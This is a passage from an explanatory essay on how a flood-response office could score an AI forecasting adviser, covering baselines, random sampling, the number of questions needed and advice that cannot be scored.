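The question is about the river because closing a road changes the number of stranded drivers but not the water level. The office should still record harm to drivers so that it can judge its decisions.

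Each entry needs a baseline forecast for the same question, made at the same time. Staff may consult the AI mainly when the river agency's forecast is unclear, so comparing the AI's score with the agency's average over all cases would be unfair to the AI.

Staff shouldn't choose which answers to score after seeing what happened, since they will remember the striking ones. The office could log everything, draw a random sample to score each week and write the resolution rules before the outcomes are known. It could also ask the adviser the same few questions every week, which would make unannounced changes to the model easier to notice.

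The main difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose the adviser improves the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. For the improvement to reach twice its standard error, the office would need:

(2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225 independent questions

At one a week, that would take more than four years, and the model would have changed several times by then. Offices facing similar hazards would have to pool their records, using the same questions and resolution rules. A single office could still find large faults, such as an adviser that assigns 90% probability to events that happen half the time.

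Parts of such a record already exist. Stair AI logged its agents' beliefs, probabilities and decisions separately, in 71,203 records over 103 matches. It calculated that 68% of the agents would have made more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. These figures come from a company's press release about betting, but they illustrate why a record needs the decision as well as the forecast. Scoring only the forecasts would have missed that good forecasts often led to poor bets.

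According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The comparison had matched cases and a strong baseline, but it used past decisions, so information about the outcomes could have leaked to the AI.

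Governments have begun to use AI forecasting systems. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry.

### Advice that has no score

Many people who work with forecasts doubt that scored questions can measure how useful an adviser is. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need to know why it is likely, what would change it and what the alternatives are. The essay presents this as an opportunity for AI, which can answer many follow-up questions cheaply, but most of those answers would never be scored.

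An office can partly verify advice by breaking it into claims. For example, "Open the northern shelter first, because the southern road will flood" contains a prediction about the road, which the office can score, and an assumption that people will be able to reach the northern shelter, which it can check. If the road predictions keep turning out wrong, the office has reason to distrust the recommendation, however sensible it sounds.

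Scoring probabilities doesn't reveal what the adviser leaves out. It could give well-calibrated chances of flooding but never mention that the hospital's generator is in the basement. That advice would be dangerous, and an office that scored only the probabilities would have no way of finding the omission until the basement flooded. Experienced staff could review a sample of answers for such omissions without knowing the outcome or whether a person or a machine wrote them. Their judgments would be less objective than a gauge reading, and good writing can sway reviewers, as may have happened in the Kenyan clinics.
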